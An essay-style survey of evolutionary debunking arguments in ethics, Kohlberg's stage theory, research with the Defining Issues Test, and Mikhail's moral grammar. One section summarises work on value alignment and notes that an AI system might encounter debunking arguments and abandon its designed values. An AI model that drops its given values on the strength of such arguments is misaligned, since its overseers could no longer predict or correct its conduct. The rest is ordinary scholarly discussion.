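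Street also rejects the idea that our ancestors survived by grasping moral truths. We pull our hands back from hot surfaces because creatures with that reflex did better than those without it. In her view, a parent's judgement that she should care for her children has a similar function. Ancestors who made that judgement looked after their children and so left more descendants, whether or not it was true. This explanation is simpler because it needs no moral facts. It also explains the widespread tendency to think that outsiders deserve worse treatment, a view many people now reject. A realist who thinks evolution led us to grasp moral truths has to explain why it also produced that tendency.

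*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out a common response, that the same argument would undermine objective reasons for belief. Few people will accept that what they have reason to believe depends on their own attitudes. Anything that learns from evidence must treat evidence as a reason, so general intelligence includes some sensitivity to reasons. However, a doctor can weigh the evidence about what would relieve a patient's pain without seeing any reason to relieve it.

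### Benevolence as a by-product of reason

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) accept Street's argument about most moral beliefs but make an exception for universal benevolence. A creature that acted on this principle would give no priority to its own survival or children, so natural selection is unlikely to have favoured belief in it directly. They argue that people reach it by reasoning. The ability to reason helped our ancestors in many other ways, and it "comes as a package that could not be economically divided by evolutionary pressures" (quoted in the blog post *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*, 2015). The package includes advanced mathematics and, they think, a grasp of moral truth.

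They compare moral axioms with theorems such as Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Believing this never helped anyone survive, but the general ability that enabled people to prove it was useful. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also add a condition to Sidgwick's tests. An intuition is most reliable if careful reflection supports it, other careful thinkers independently agree, and it can't plausibly be explained by evolution or another process that would produce it whether or not it was true. They argue that benevolence meets this last condition and egoism does not, which would resolve Sidgwick's dualism. If they are right, any sufficiently capable reasoner might discover benevolence, and Singer has raised this possibility for superintelligent beings.

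Street had considered this kind of reply. She thinks that grasping independent moral truths would take a highly specialised capacity, and that such capacities, like the human eye, don't arise as side effects of selection for something else. The accidental appearance of such a capacity would be astonishing, but her argument assumes that moral discovery needs one. If general reasoning is enough, there is no second capacity to explain. De Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that evolution is more likely to produce a broad ability to reason than one that reaches only the useful truths.

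The comparison with Fermat's theorem is not very close, though. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in steps that other mathematicians could check. Benevolence follows from Sidgwick's two claims about the good, but nobody derives those claims from anything else. Davies objects that people are meant simply to see that the claims are true, and that it is unclear how reason enables them to do so.

A belief also doesn't become more likely to be true just because evolution did not favour it directly. *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* points out that if belief in benevolence is a by-product of reasoning, this already explains why people hold it, whether or not it is true. Capable people have reasoned their way to many elaborate but mistaken philosophical systems that did not help them survive. Others suspect that benevolence does have a debunking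 explanation. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, devotes a chapter to a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how the belief could have arisen without tracking the truth. This doesn't show that the belief did arise that way, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument works only if there is no plausible account of this kind.

### Whether evolution explains egoism

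De Lazari-Radek and Singer also need egoism to be a product of evolution, which is less obvious than it sounds. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, asked whether he would die for his brother, said no, but that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins. A full brother shares on average half of his genes and a first cousin an eighth, so either sacrifice would be expected to save as many copies of his genes as it lost. Evolution should therefore favour concern for kin as well as for oneself. The philosopher Roger Crisp argued that this makes egoism at least as hard to debunk as benevolence.

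Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that evolution would not select egoism as a principle, but argue that looking after itself usually helps a creature reproduce, while making sacrifices for strangers outside its group usually doesn't. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive", which seems fair because it relies on a difference of degree.

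Crisp had also defended egoism by pointing out that no one doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 just because evolution played a role in our ability to add. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that getting mathematics wrong would not have helped our ancestors survive, whereas false moral beliefs might well have. If they are right, the reason Street's argument doesn't undermine mathematics doesn't extend to ethics. The case for benevolence then depends on the claim that the reliable part of our capacity to reason also gives us moral insight.

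Crisp has since become more sympathetic to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's conclusion. Crisp (2025) imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants sacrifice value for no reason and another whose inhabitants freely sacrifice their own good for others. He thinks it is easier to doubt that the wasteful people are rational than that the unselfish ones are. But he doubts that thinkers agree on benevolence as widely as de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest. They cite Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism, and he objects that the principles of kindness in these traditions stress roles and reciprocity and are mostly far from impersonal utilitarianism. An egoist could cite the same traditions, since they also allow or require some self-love.

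### Benevolence without the badness of pain

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants for the sake of argument that evolution explains partiality but cannot explain benevolence. He points out that universal benevolence specifies whose good counts and how much, but not what is good for anyone. To apply it, people need other beliefs, such as that pain is bad and pleasure is good. Evolution explains these beliefs even more easily than it explains partiality, because creatures that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants.

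De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore face a dilemma. If an evolutionary explanation undermines a belief, it undermines the belief that suffering is bad as well as the belief in partiality. If it doesn't, they can keep their belief about suffering, but people who think they owe more to their own children can keep that belief too. Kahane allows that some unusual views of the good life might survive evolutionary explanation, such as the view that it consists in ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths. An impartial reasoner who accepted one of these would try to spread contemplation and would not think agony is bad.

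De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested that if evolution undermines every theory of well-being equally, no theory gains an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this situation to that of cult members who disagree about why their leader is great, then discover that they admire him only because he brainwashed them. They shouldn't resume the argument on equal terms, because none of them still has a reason to think he is great.

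They might instead say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but defenders of partiality say the same about favouring their children. Or they might say that anyone in pain can just feel that it is bad. Kahane replies that this would be a different route to moral knowledge from general reason, and that feeling what pain is like is not the same as perceiving that it is bad. If feeling pain does show that it is bad, that counts against the view that general intelligence is enough. A being that had never felt anything could deduce that everyone's good counts equally, but it would lack our evidence about what is good or bad for anyone. To get that evidence, it would need to experience valence (the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience) itself or have testimony from creatures that had.

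### Ideally coherent eccentrics

Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future like anyone else, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. In Street's version, which Davies retells, the man's dentist offers him an operation next Tuesday without anaesthetic or next Wednesday with it. If Wednesday is even slightly inconvenient, he chooses Tuesday. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree with Parfit that the man has a reason to avoid the agony whether or not he cares about it. Street defended him in a 2009 paper about what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, people who reason faultlessly from strange values. She thinks that an agent's reasons depend on the values they happen to start with, so someone who would remain indifferent after perfect reflection isn't making a mistake.

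The man with the dentist is an imperfect example because he minds the pain as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) notes that his earlier and later selves would be in conflict. An ideally coherent Caligula is a simpler example. He values torturing people, knows exactly what it does to them, and would value it just as much after considering every fact and argument. Street accepts that, relative to his values, he has reason to torture. Many philosophers consider this a good reason to reject her view.

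If there are objective moral truths, Caligula is missing one. A realist who thinks general intelligence is enough to discover them must say that he has reasoned badly somewhere, even though his beliefs are consistent and his predictions accurate. The natural candidate is his failure to see that benevolence is self-evident. But we can imagine that Caligula is also a superb mathematician who finds the axioms of arithmetic perfectly obvious. If such a person is possible, mathematical insight doesn't guarantee moral insight, and discovering moral truths takes something more. A follower of Sidgwick has to deny that such a person is possible. Our being able to imagine him doesn't prove that he is possible, since people can also imagine finding the largest prime number. Still, nobody has shown that he involves a contradiction, as Euclid did for a largest prime.

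### If mathematical knowledge is easy

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane questions whether mathematics is a good model for ethics. In a 2012 article in *Ethics*, he examined the claim that false mathematical beliefs would have harmed our ancestors. Suppose one lion is behind a bush and another is behind a tree. Someone who concludes that there are no lions about will probably be eaten, but the danger comes from the lions. One lion and another lion make two lions as a matter of logic, and this would be true even if numbers did not exist. Realists about mathematics, who believe in independent facts about numbers, still have to explain why evolution would have made us good at detecting those facts. On this argument, Singer and de Lazari-Radek are wrong to think that survival value protects mathematics but not ethics.

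In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Clarke-Doane describes a better defence of mathematical knowledge, called pluralism. In Euclidean geometry, exactly one line parallel to a given line passes through a given point not on it, while in hyperbolic geometry many do. Both systems are consistent and each is true of its own kind of space, so mathematicians don't ask which is the true one. Pluralists say the same about other parts of mathematics. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, so pluralists hold that it is true of some universes of sets and false of others.

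If mathematical pluralism is correct, mathematical knowledge is comparatively easy to acquire. People who had started with other consistent axioms would have known truths about a different mathematical structure. Consistency isn't quite sufficient, since a consistent theory can imply false claims about which proofs exist, but a reasoner that avoids such errors will almost certainly reach truths about some structure. It doesn't need a special faculty to identify the one true system, because many systems are equally true.

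A realist could try pluralism about ethics too. Suppose there are facts about what people "ought-B" to do, by the standard of universal benevolence, and facts about what they "ought-E" to do, by the standard of egoism. A woman with one dose of medicine ought-B to give it to a stranger and ought-E to keep it. She can know both facts with certainty and still wonder whether to give the medicine away. Someone who knows both geometries can only wonder which one suits a purpose or describes physical space. Clarke-Doane concludes that the question of what to do is not about any further fact.

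Realists can reply that one "ought" is privileged and settles what to do. A reasoner must then find the right moral system among many consistent ones, a difficulty that pluralist mathematics does not have. Realists can also reject pluralism about mathematics, itself a controversial view, and hold that there is only one true theory of sets. Ethics and mathematics would then be alike again, but insight into axioms would be as mysterious in mathematics as Mackie thought it was in ethics.

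T. M. Scanlon instead holds that each domain, such as mathematics or morality, has its own standards of truth. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that this view avoids Street's original dilemma, because it doesn't require evolution to have tracked moral truth, but faces another version of it. Scanlon's view also gives little reason to think that skill in one domain carries over to another.

### Two consistent reasoners

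Suppose Anna and Ben reason perfectly and agree on every non-moral fact. Each is about to get a two-hour headache and has one painkiller that would prevent it. Each could instead give the pill to a stranger, who will otherwise have ten hours of equally bad pain. Nobody will find out what they do. Both score each option by adding the hours of pain they spare themselves to *w* times the hours they spare the stranger. Anna accepts impartial benevolence, so her *w* is 1, and giving the pill away scores 10 while keeping it scores 2. Ben rejects benevolence, so his *w* is 0, and giving the pill away scores 0 while keeping it still scores 2. He would give the pill away if his *w* were above 0.2. Logic requires him to apply his values consistently, but it doesn't determine what his *w* should be.

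Further facts might change what Ben does without changing his principle. If the stranger were the only surgeon who could operate on Ben next week, Ben might give up the pill for his own sake. Sidgwick's axiom of justice doesn't change his principle either, because he agrees that the stranger would be equally entitled to keep a pill and that everyone ought to look after themselves.

Sidgwick thought he could answer an egoist who claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, and not only good for him. If Ben claims this, Anna can ask why his happiness should matter more from that point of view than an equal amount of someone else's. Ben can avoid the argument by saying only that his relief is good for him, and taking no position on what is good from the universe's point of view.

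Anna's next argument comes from Parfit. Ben counts a pain next year as much as the same pain today, so he agrees that a pain's timing doesn't affect how bad it is. Anna asks why it should matter whose pain it is. Ben answers that next year's pain will be his and the stranger's won't. Anna might reply that there is no lasting self that has both of Ben's pains, only a series of connected experiences. Crisp now finds this view more plausible than he did, and he thinks it threatens egoism more than utilitarianism. But he notes that an egoist could accept it and still try to make his own series of experiences go as well as possible.

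The most uncomfortable case for Ben is one in which he can press a button that spares the stranger ten hours of pain, with no effect on himself or anyone else. With *w* at 0, he has no preference about whether to press it. Crisp thinks no reasonable person can deny that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness. This might move Ben to raise *w* a little, and a small value would still let him keep the painkiller. Crisp and Parfit have both suggested that Sidgwick overlooked this kind of compromise, in which self-interest and benevolence each carry some weight. If Ben keeps *w* at 0, he contradicts neither logic nor any fact that he and Anna agree on.

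Anna could also tell Ben that evolution explains his self-concern. That might persuade him to stop calling egoism an objective truth, but he could still want his own relief and act on that desire.

Ben can ask Anna, as Kahane does, how she knows that the stranger's pain is bad. He can also use an objection from Davies, who points out that everyone's good is equally important to the universe if nobody's has any importance, just as equal weights in a sum over all people could all be 0. The claim that Sidgwick found self-evident therefore rules out favouritism but not indifference. To rule out indifference, Anna needs the further premise that somebody's good matters objectively, which Ben doesn't find evident.

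Lastly, Anna and Ben can each treat the other's disagreement as evidence. Sidgwick held that if someone disagrees with me and I have no more reason to suspect an error in his mind than in my own, I should become neutral, at least for a time. Crisp recommends suspending judgement in such cases. Anna and Ben would then be less confident, but they still wouldn't know what to do with the pill. If the principle of benevolence is true, Ben lacks something that Anna has, and a better proof from shared premises won't provide it. He might lack an insight of reason, as Price believed, but he doesn't lack skill at inference and prediction, which he and Anna share.

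### Debunking and the values given to AI

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, apply these arguments to the problem of getting highly capable AI systems to act on appropriate values. Many technical proposals aim to align such systems with human preferences. If evolution gave people those preferences without regard to moral truth, a system that followed them faithfully could repeat human mistakes on a much larger scale.

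How much this matters depends on which values an argument undermines. A local debunking argument, such as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument against egoism, leaves other values for engineers to use. An argument against the belief that humans matter more than other beings would leave them unsure how to weigh human interests against those of an AI. A global argument such as Street's, combined with realism, might leave them without any values they could justify. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer whose evidence wrongly suggests that all her values are hopelessly mistaken. They think she shouldn't simply build her values into the system, even if those values are correct.

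An engineer might tell the system to act on whatever moral theory turns out to be true. But choosing that instruction is a value judgement, so a global debunking argument applies to it too. Kahane's objection raises a similar difficulty for an engineer who trusts only universal benevolence. She could design a system that gives everyone's good equal weight, but she would have no justified belief about what counts as good.

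Where an argument undermines only some values, Dale and Saad suggest that engineers could correct those values, rely on the others, or use the system only where the doubtful values make no difference. They favour a parliamentary approach to alignment, similar to proposals that give rival moral theories something like seats in a legislature. They also warn that an AI system might come across debunking arguments itself and change its values, whether or not the arguments are sound. A system that abandoned its values for this reason would probably be vulnerable to other kinds of alignment failure.

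## Does moral reasoning develop along with logical ability?

From the 1950s until his death in 1987, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied how people reason about right and wrong. He concluded that a child's logical ability limits how far her moral reasoning can develop, but doesn't guarantee that it will develop that far. If he was right, mature moral reasoning takes more than general intelligence.

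### Piaget's logic and Heinz's choice

Kohlberg took his account of logic from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. A four-year-old who watches someone pour water from a wide glass into a narrow one will usually say that there is now more water. At about seven, children can reverse the pouring in their heads and realise that the amount hasn't changed. Piaget called this stage concrete operations, because children can reason like this only about things they can see or picture. From about eleven, they begin to reason systematically about possibilities, which Piaget called formal operations. To find out what makes a pendulum swing faster, they change only the length of the string, then only the weight.

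Piaget described this advance in terms of four logical transformations. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) lists them as identity, negation, reciprocal and correlative. A child can cancel the effect of a weight on a pair of scales by taking it off (negation) or by putting an equal weight on the other side (reciprocal). At the formal stage, she understands how these two methods are related.

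Piaget also asked children about morality. Older children think it is worse to break one cup while sneaking jam than fifteen by accident, because they consider motives. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Moral Judgment* explains that, in Piaget's view, a child's progress depends partly on her cognitive maturity, but also on how often she deals with other children as equals and how authoritarian her parents are.

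Kohlberg's best-known dilemma concerns a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her, and he charges ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to lower it or to let him pay later. Should Heinz steal the drug? Kohlberg assigned people to stages by the reasons they gave, not by whether they said yes or no. Typical answers run like this:

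| Moral stage | Reason to steal | Reason not to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | He'll get into trouble if he lets her die. | He'll go to jail. |
| 2. Self-interest | He needs her at home. | A prison sentence would cost him more than he'd gain. |
| 3. Approval and close relationships | A loving husband would do it. | Decent people don't steal. |
| 4. Law and social order | He took on a duty to her when they married, and he can accept the penalty. | Society would fall apart if people broke the law whenever it suited them. |
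| 5. Social contract | Laws exist to protect people's rights, and this one would cost her life. | He benefits from a fair system of law and should try to change it openly. |
| 6. Universal principles | Anyone would agree that life comes before property if they didn't know whose place they would occupy. | Other patients may need the same dose just as badly. |

Few people give the answers in the last two rows. Narvaez and Bock (2002) note that researchers using Kohlberg's interview find little Stage 5 reasoning and virtually no Stage 6 reasoning.

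### Necessary but not sufficient

Kohlberg and his colleague Robert Selman placed perspective-taking, the ability to work out how a situation looks to someone else, between logic and morality. To give a Stage 3 answer, a child has to imagine how an onlooker would see Heinz's marriage. A Stage 4 answer requires her to consider Heinz from the standpoint of a whole society, most of whose members will never meet him.

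The hypothesis is that each logical stage is necessary but not sufficient for the matching stage of perspective-taking, which is necessary but not sufficient for the matching moral stage. If we give matching stages the same number and call a person's logical, perspective-taking and moral stages *L*, *P* and *M*, the hypothesis means that *M* ≤ *P* ≤ *L*. For example, a girl may have *L* = 4 and *M* = 2, but not *L* = 2 and *M* = 4.

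Leaving out perspective-taking, the hypothesis predicts the following pattern for a large group of people of different ages:

| Logical stage | Moral 1 | Moral 2 | Moral 3 | Moral 4 | Moral 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early concrete | some people | nobody | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| 2. Consolidated concrete | some people | some people | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| 3. Beginning formal | some people | some people | some people | nobody | nobody |
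| 4. Early basic formal | some people | some people | some people | some people | nobody |
| 5. Consolidated formal | some people | some people | some people | some people | some people |

If logical ability were sufficient as well as necessary for moral reasoning, everyone would be on the diagonal. If the two developed separately, there would be people in every cell.

Perspective-taking, as Selman and Kohlberg define it, is mostly part of general intelligence. Swindlers need it to know how an offer looks to a victim, and chess players need it to know what an opponent expects. The most informative cases are therefore people whose logic and perspective-taking are both ahead of their moral reasoning. They can work out what Heinz, his wife and the druggist each think and want, but still reason about the theft as though only Heinz's interests mattered.

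### Testing the prerequisites

Smith (1978), in *Moral Reasoning*, tested 100 children aged eight to fourteen and found positive correlations among logical thinking, role-taking and moral reasoning. These correlations fit the hypothesis, but they would also appear if all three abilities simply improved with age.

Even the empty cells can mislead, because any skill that children usually acquire early will look like a prerequisite for one they acquire late. Nearly everyone learns to walk before learning to play chess, so a table comparing the two skills would have hardly any chess players who couldn't walk. But some people who have never been able to walk play chess.

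The psychologist Lawrence Walker used a better method: he tried to raise children's moral stage. In 1979 he and Boyd Richards reported exposing adolescents at moral Stage 3 to Stage 4 reasoning. Those who had reached the matching level of formal logic tended to advance, and those who had only begun to use formal operations did not. In 1980 Walker ran a similar experiment with younger children at moral Stage 2. Some had already reached the logical and perspective-taking stages that match moral Stage 3, while others lacked one or both. After a short session of Stage 3 arguments, only the children who had reached both moved up.

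These results are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the children started at the same moral stage and heard the same kind of arguments. But they don't show that the particular logical operations caused the difference in outcomes. Walker couldn't assign children to logical stages at random, and those with more advanced logic may have been quicker to learn anything, including what the experimenter considered a good answer.

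In 1982, Norma Haan and colleagues found people whose moral reasoning was more advanced than their logical stage should have allowed, and concluded that logical development is not a precondition for moral development. A few such people are weak evidence against the hypothesis that it is, because tests misclassify some people. If 200 people all have matching logical and moral stages, but the logic test places one in ten of them a stage too low, 20 people will wrongly appear to be exceptions. But a defender of the hypothesis can't attribute every exception to test error without making the hypothesis untestable.

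Whether a child fits the hypothesis also depends on which stages the researcher pairs. Lumen Learning's *Moral Development*, another textbook chapter, pairs Kohlberg's first two stages with the preschool years, before concrete operations. A seven-year-old who has just understood the water problem and gives a Stage 2 answer would fit the hypothesis under that pairing, but would be an exception under the one in the table above.

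The claim that logic is not sufficient has more support. Kohlberg wrote in 1976 that over half of older adolescents and adults are capable of full formal reasoning but that only about a tenth reason at Stages 5 and 6. Many people can therefore solve Piaget's hardest problems and still discuss Heinz in terms of the law or what a good husband would do.

### Moral scores and intelligence

Kohlberg's interviews may have underestimated people who reasoned well but explained themselves badly. Rest and colleagues argue that people can report their conclusions much better than they can report how they reached them. They also observe that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Kohlberg used to define Stage 6, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists.

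In the 1970s James Rest designed a multiple-choice alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). It presents dilemmas such as Heinz's, each followed by a list of considerations, for example "whether a community's laws are going to be upheld". People rate the importance of each item and rank the top four. They score higher for favouring items about ideals that everyone could share than for favouring items about existing rules or personal interests. Kohlberg thought this method was too easy to be true and compared it to alchemy.

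The DIT asks people to rate brief, abstract sentences, so it might simply measure how well they read. According to Rest himself, people give a low rating to an item that doesn't make sense to them, so someone who can't follow an argument about the social contract will score as if she had rejected it. The psychologist David Lykken asked what the DIT would still measure after researchers controlled for verbal intelligence.

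In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) studied two groups of adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent for intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher on the test, which measures moral reasoning, than their average peers and even than college freshmen four or five years older. This is evidence against the view that high scores reflect life experience, since the freshmen had more of it. The adolescents' advantage seemed to come from their verbal ability and not from any of the other psychological variables in the study.

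Stephen Thoma and colleagues replied in 1999 with a review of more than 20 studies. According to *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000), the review showed that DIT scores help predict outcomes such as gains over time, responses to moral education, professional decisions and political attitudes, even after researchers allow for verbal ability or general intelligence.

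Verbal ability may explain why one thirteen-year-old outscores another on tests of moral reasoning, while something else explains why people's scores rise as they get older. In a dozen studies covering 755 students, scores rose during college by about 0.8 standard deviations, enough for the average senior to outscore nearly four-fifths of freshmen. *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults* (1984) tested 61 people twice, two years apart, and controlled for verbal ability. Their moral scores rose significantly. Women scored higher than men, but verbal ability accounted for that difference.

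Results differ for younger children. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, gave 129 children between six and eight an intelligence test based on patterns of figures, then told them four stories about everyday wrongdoing. They found no significant correlation between intelligence and moral development in any story. With a group of that size, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.17 to be significant, so they could have missed a weak link. Still, the link with intelligence looks strongest when the moral test consists of difficult sentences and the subjects are old enough to read them.

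There is little other evidence. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a systematic review, found only 11 studies on moral development and general intelligence. Another review, *Intelligence and Moral Development*, reports contradictory results and criticizes researchers who treat giftedness as the same thing as intelligence.

### Who decides which answers are better?

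A very intelligent woman will get a low score on the DIT if she thinks Heinz should obey the law because God commands it, and that no one may question God's commands. Rest and colleagues call the highest form of moral thinking postconventional, and define it as basing obligations on shared ideals that are open to scrutiny. They say religious views closed to scrutiny don't qualify. Nietzsche's views don't qualify either, nor does A. J. Ayer's view that moral judgements merely express approval or disapproval. Killen and Smetana (2015) note that researchers who study moral judgement have taken their definition of morality mainly from philosophers in Kant's tradition. The National Association of Scholars' *Moral Maturity or Rigid Ideology?*, an opinion piece, objects that the scoring in effect ranks Kant and Mill as more mature than Hume and Aristotle.

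If the researchers put their own moral views into the scoring, there is a serious problem with using the scores as evidence about moral discovery, because a correlation between logic and moral stage would show that clever people tend to agree with the researchers. Careful scoring can't fix this. *Mode of Effective Connectivity within a Putative Neural Network Differentiates Moral Cognitions*, a brain-imaging study, reports a reliability of 0.88 for two expert scorers of Kohlberg's interview, which shows only that they applied his manual in much the same way.

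Some critics suspected that these moral views were political. In a 1983 study by Nicholas Emler and colleagues, conservative students filled in the DIT a second time as they thought a radical would, and their scores went up. They shouldn't have been able to raise their scores if the test measured the most advanced reasoning they were capable of. Rest and colleagues reply that moral reasoning and politics can be correlated without being identical, as height and weight are. They put the correlation between DIT scores and political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.65, so the two share roughly 16 to 42 per cent of their variance. But Emler's result is more than a correlation, because it shows that the students understood the higher-scoring answers and didn't believe them.

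Kohlberg answered the charge of bias by saying that his stages describe the structure of people's reasoning, not its content, which is why people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal. He also spent his last decade on a scoring system meant to remove content completely. However, a preference for one structure can still be a moral preference. Someone who thinks loyalty to his family matters more than impartial principles has a view about ethics, and Kohlberg's system places him below someone who disagrees.

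His better reply was that the higher stages solve problems that the lower ones can't. He called his test of a good solution "ideal reversibility", or moral musical chairs. Everyone in the dilemma imagines changing places with everyone else, and a claim counts only if the person making it would still accept it after the change. The druggist claims that he may charge what he likes, but he would no longer accept this if he imagined being the dying woman. She claims that her life matters more than his profit, and she could still say so in his place.

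One part of this reply works without assuming that any particular moral view is correct. People at Stage 4 often infer that a rule is right from the fact that it is in force. Hume's point about "is" and "ought" shows that this is a bad inference, and a good reasoner could notice the mistake whatever its own moral views. But finding a mistake in Stage 4 doesn't prove that Stage 5 is correct, since someone who stops trusting established rules might become an egoist instead.

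Kohlberg's game of musical chairs doesn't refute the egoist. Ben, who gave the stranger's pain no weight, can imagine being the stranger in detail and predict that he would want the painkiller, but he denies that this gives him a reason to hand it over now. Playing the game well takes general ability to imagine each position, but it also requires counting each position equally, which is Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence in another form.

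The game does not always produce agreement, either. Rest and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of an eleven-member American commission that wrote rules for research on human subjects. Its members could agree about particular cases but not about the principles that justified their verdicts. Partly for this reason, Rest's group gave up Kohlberg's Stage 6 and defined its own top category broadly enough to include both Rawls and his libertarian critic Robert Nozick. Rawls thought justice requires arranging the economy to benefit the worst off, and Nozick thought redistributing income violates people's rights. They cannot both be right, so a person can reach the top category and be badly mistaken about what is just. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of tests of moral decision-making, similarly argues that because the DIT measures development, it is of limited use for studying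 differences among morally mature people, such as those between utilitarians and their opponents.

### Whether philosophers judge more reliably

Researchers can look for errors in moral judgement without deciding which answers are right. If people's verdict on a case depends on which other case they read first, some of them must be wrong.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman used this idea in a 2012 study of professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public. In one pair of cases, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by pulling a switch that diverts it towards one person and in the other by pushing someone into its path. People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as everyone else's. It even influenced which general principles the philosophers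 endorsed afterwards, such as that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

Philosophers are good at logic, have read a lot about trolley cases and are interested in the answers. Yet many of them seem to have made a judgement for a bad reason and then used their skill to find a principle that fitted it. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman still found this effect when they asked philosophers to think carefully before answering, and among those who said they were experts on such cases or had held stable opinions about them. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists for five well-known biases and found that some affected them too, although in some cases they did slightly better than laypeople.

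This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will discover moral truth by studying philosophy, but it doesn't show that discovering it requires a moral sense. The order in which questions are asked also affects many human judgements that have nothing to do with ethics. A reasoner that considered both trolley cases together, or in every possible order, could avoid the error using only general ability. It would still need some reason beyond consistency to think that one verdict was correct.

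### What a gap could mean

A seventeen-year-old might find all of Piaget's problems easy but, when asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, say only that he should if he is unlikely to be caught. Her logical stage would be far ahead of her moral stage, and there are several possible explanations.

She may lack experience. If her parents have always made her decisions, she may never have had to settle a dispute with equals. If so, discussion with others should help. Rest and colleagues cite a review of over 50 educational programmes, in which discussing dilemmas raised DIT scores by 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in comparison groups. That average gain is real but modest, and some students may just have learned what their teachers liked to hear.

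She may also lack interest. To find out, a researcher could ask her to answer as a judge she admires. If she then gives a fluent Stage 5 answer, she understands that way of thinking but doesn't use it for herself. She may have considered the judge's reasoning and found it unconvincing, so her answer wouldn't show that she knows what is right and doesn't care. Similarly, Emler's conservative students could imitate radicals without agreeing with them.

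If neither experience nor interest closes the gap, she may be missing some extra structure, such as a disposition to treat other people's suffering as important in itself. This explanation is the most relevant to whether general intelligence is enough, but it is also the hardest to establish. A researcher would have to rule out the other explanations and show that higher-stage answers are closer to the truth, which the scoring assumes.

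Even if every child in Walker's studies had been at the moral stage that matched their logical stage, that would not prove that logic is enough, either. Nearly all of the children would also have had ordinary human sympathies, a fear of pain and years of being told to share. Improvements in logic may have helped them only because they already had feelings to reason about.

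## How children learn moral rules

Kohlberg asked children to explain their moral judgements, but children also draw distinctions they can't explain. For example, they distinguish harm that someone uses as a means from harm that someone only foresees as a side effect. A torturer uses pain to make a prisoner talk, whereas a dentist knows that drilling will hurt but doesn't need the pain to mend the tooth. Few adults could state this principle, and fewer teach it, yet children seem to acquire it. If ordinary learning can't explain how, humans probably start life with some moral structure that general intelligence doesn't include.

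### Mikhail's moral grammar

A five-year-old can turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into the question "is the dog that is barking hungry?" She moves the second "is" to the front, although moving the first would be a simpler rule and nobody has told her it is wrong. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from examples like this that children have an innate faculty of language, which limits the grammars they consider. *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (2020) explains that, on this view, the faculty's structure lets children learn language without teaching, even from poor or misleading examples. John Rawls suggested in 1971 that people's sense of justice might resemble their sense of grammar. The legal scholar John Mikhail turned this suggestion into a research programme, outlined in his 2007 paper *Universal moral grammar*.

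Much of Mikhail's evidence comes from trolley cases like those that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers. In 2007 Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues reported the judgements of several thousand visitors to a website. About 85 per cent would permit turning the trolley away from five people and towards one, but only about 12 per cent would permit pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. In two other cases, the side track looped back to the five. When only the body of a man on the loop could stop the trolley, 56 per cent would permit turning it. When a heavy object behind him would stop it, so that his death was a side effect, 72 per cent would. Most people who judged turning the trolley and pushing the man differently couldn't give an adequate reason.

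According to Mikhail, people reach these verdicts by unconsciously working out the structure of an act, much as listeners work out the structure of a sentence. They put the events in order and identify what causes what. They mark the deaths as bad effects and the rescue as a good one. Then they infer the agent's intentions by assuming he aims at the good effect unless something suggests otherwise. Anything on the causal path from his bodily movement to that goal is a means, and anything that branches off the path is a side effect. In the footbridge case, the push leads to the rescue through the man's collision with the trolley, so the collision is a means. In the lever case, the pull leads to the rescue by changing the trolley's course, and the death of the man on the side track is a side effect.

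Mikhail then needs only a few principles to derive the verdicts. One prohibits intentional killing and battery (harmful contact without consent). Another, the principle of double effect, permits an act with a bad side effect if the good outweighs the bad and there is no better way to achieve the good. This permits turning the trolley but not pushing the man, because the harm to him is a means of saving the others.

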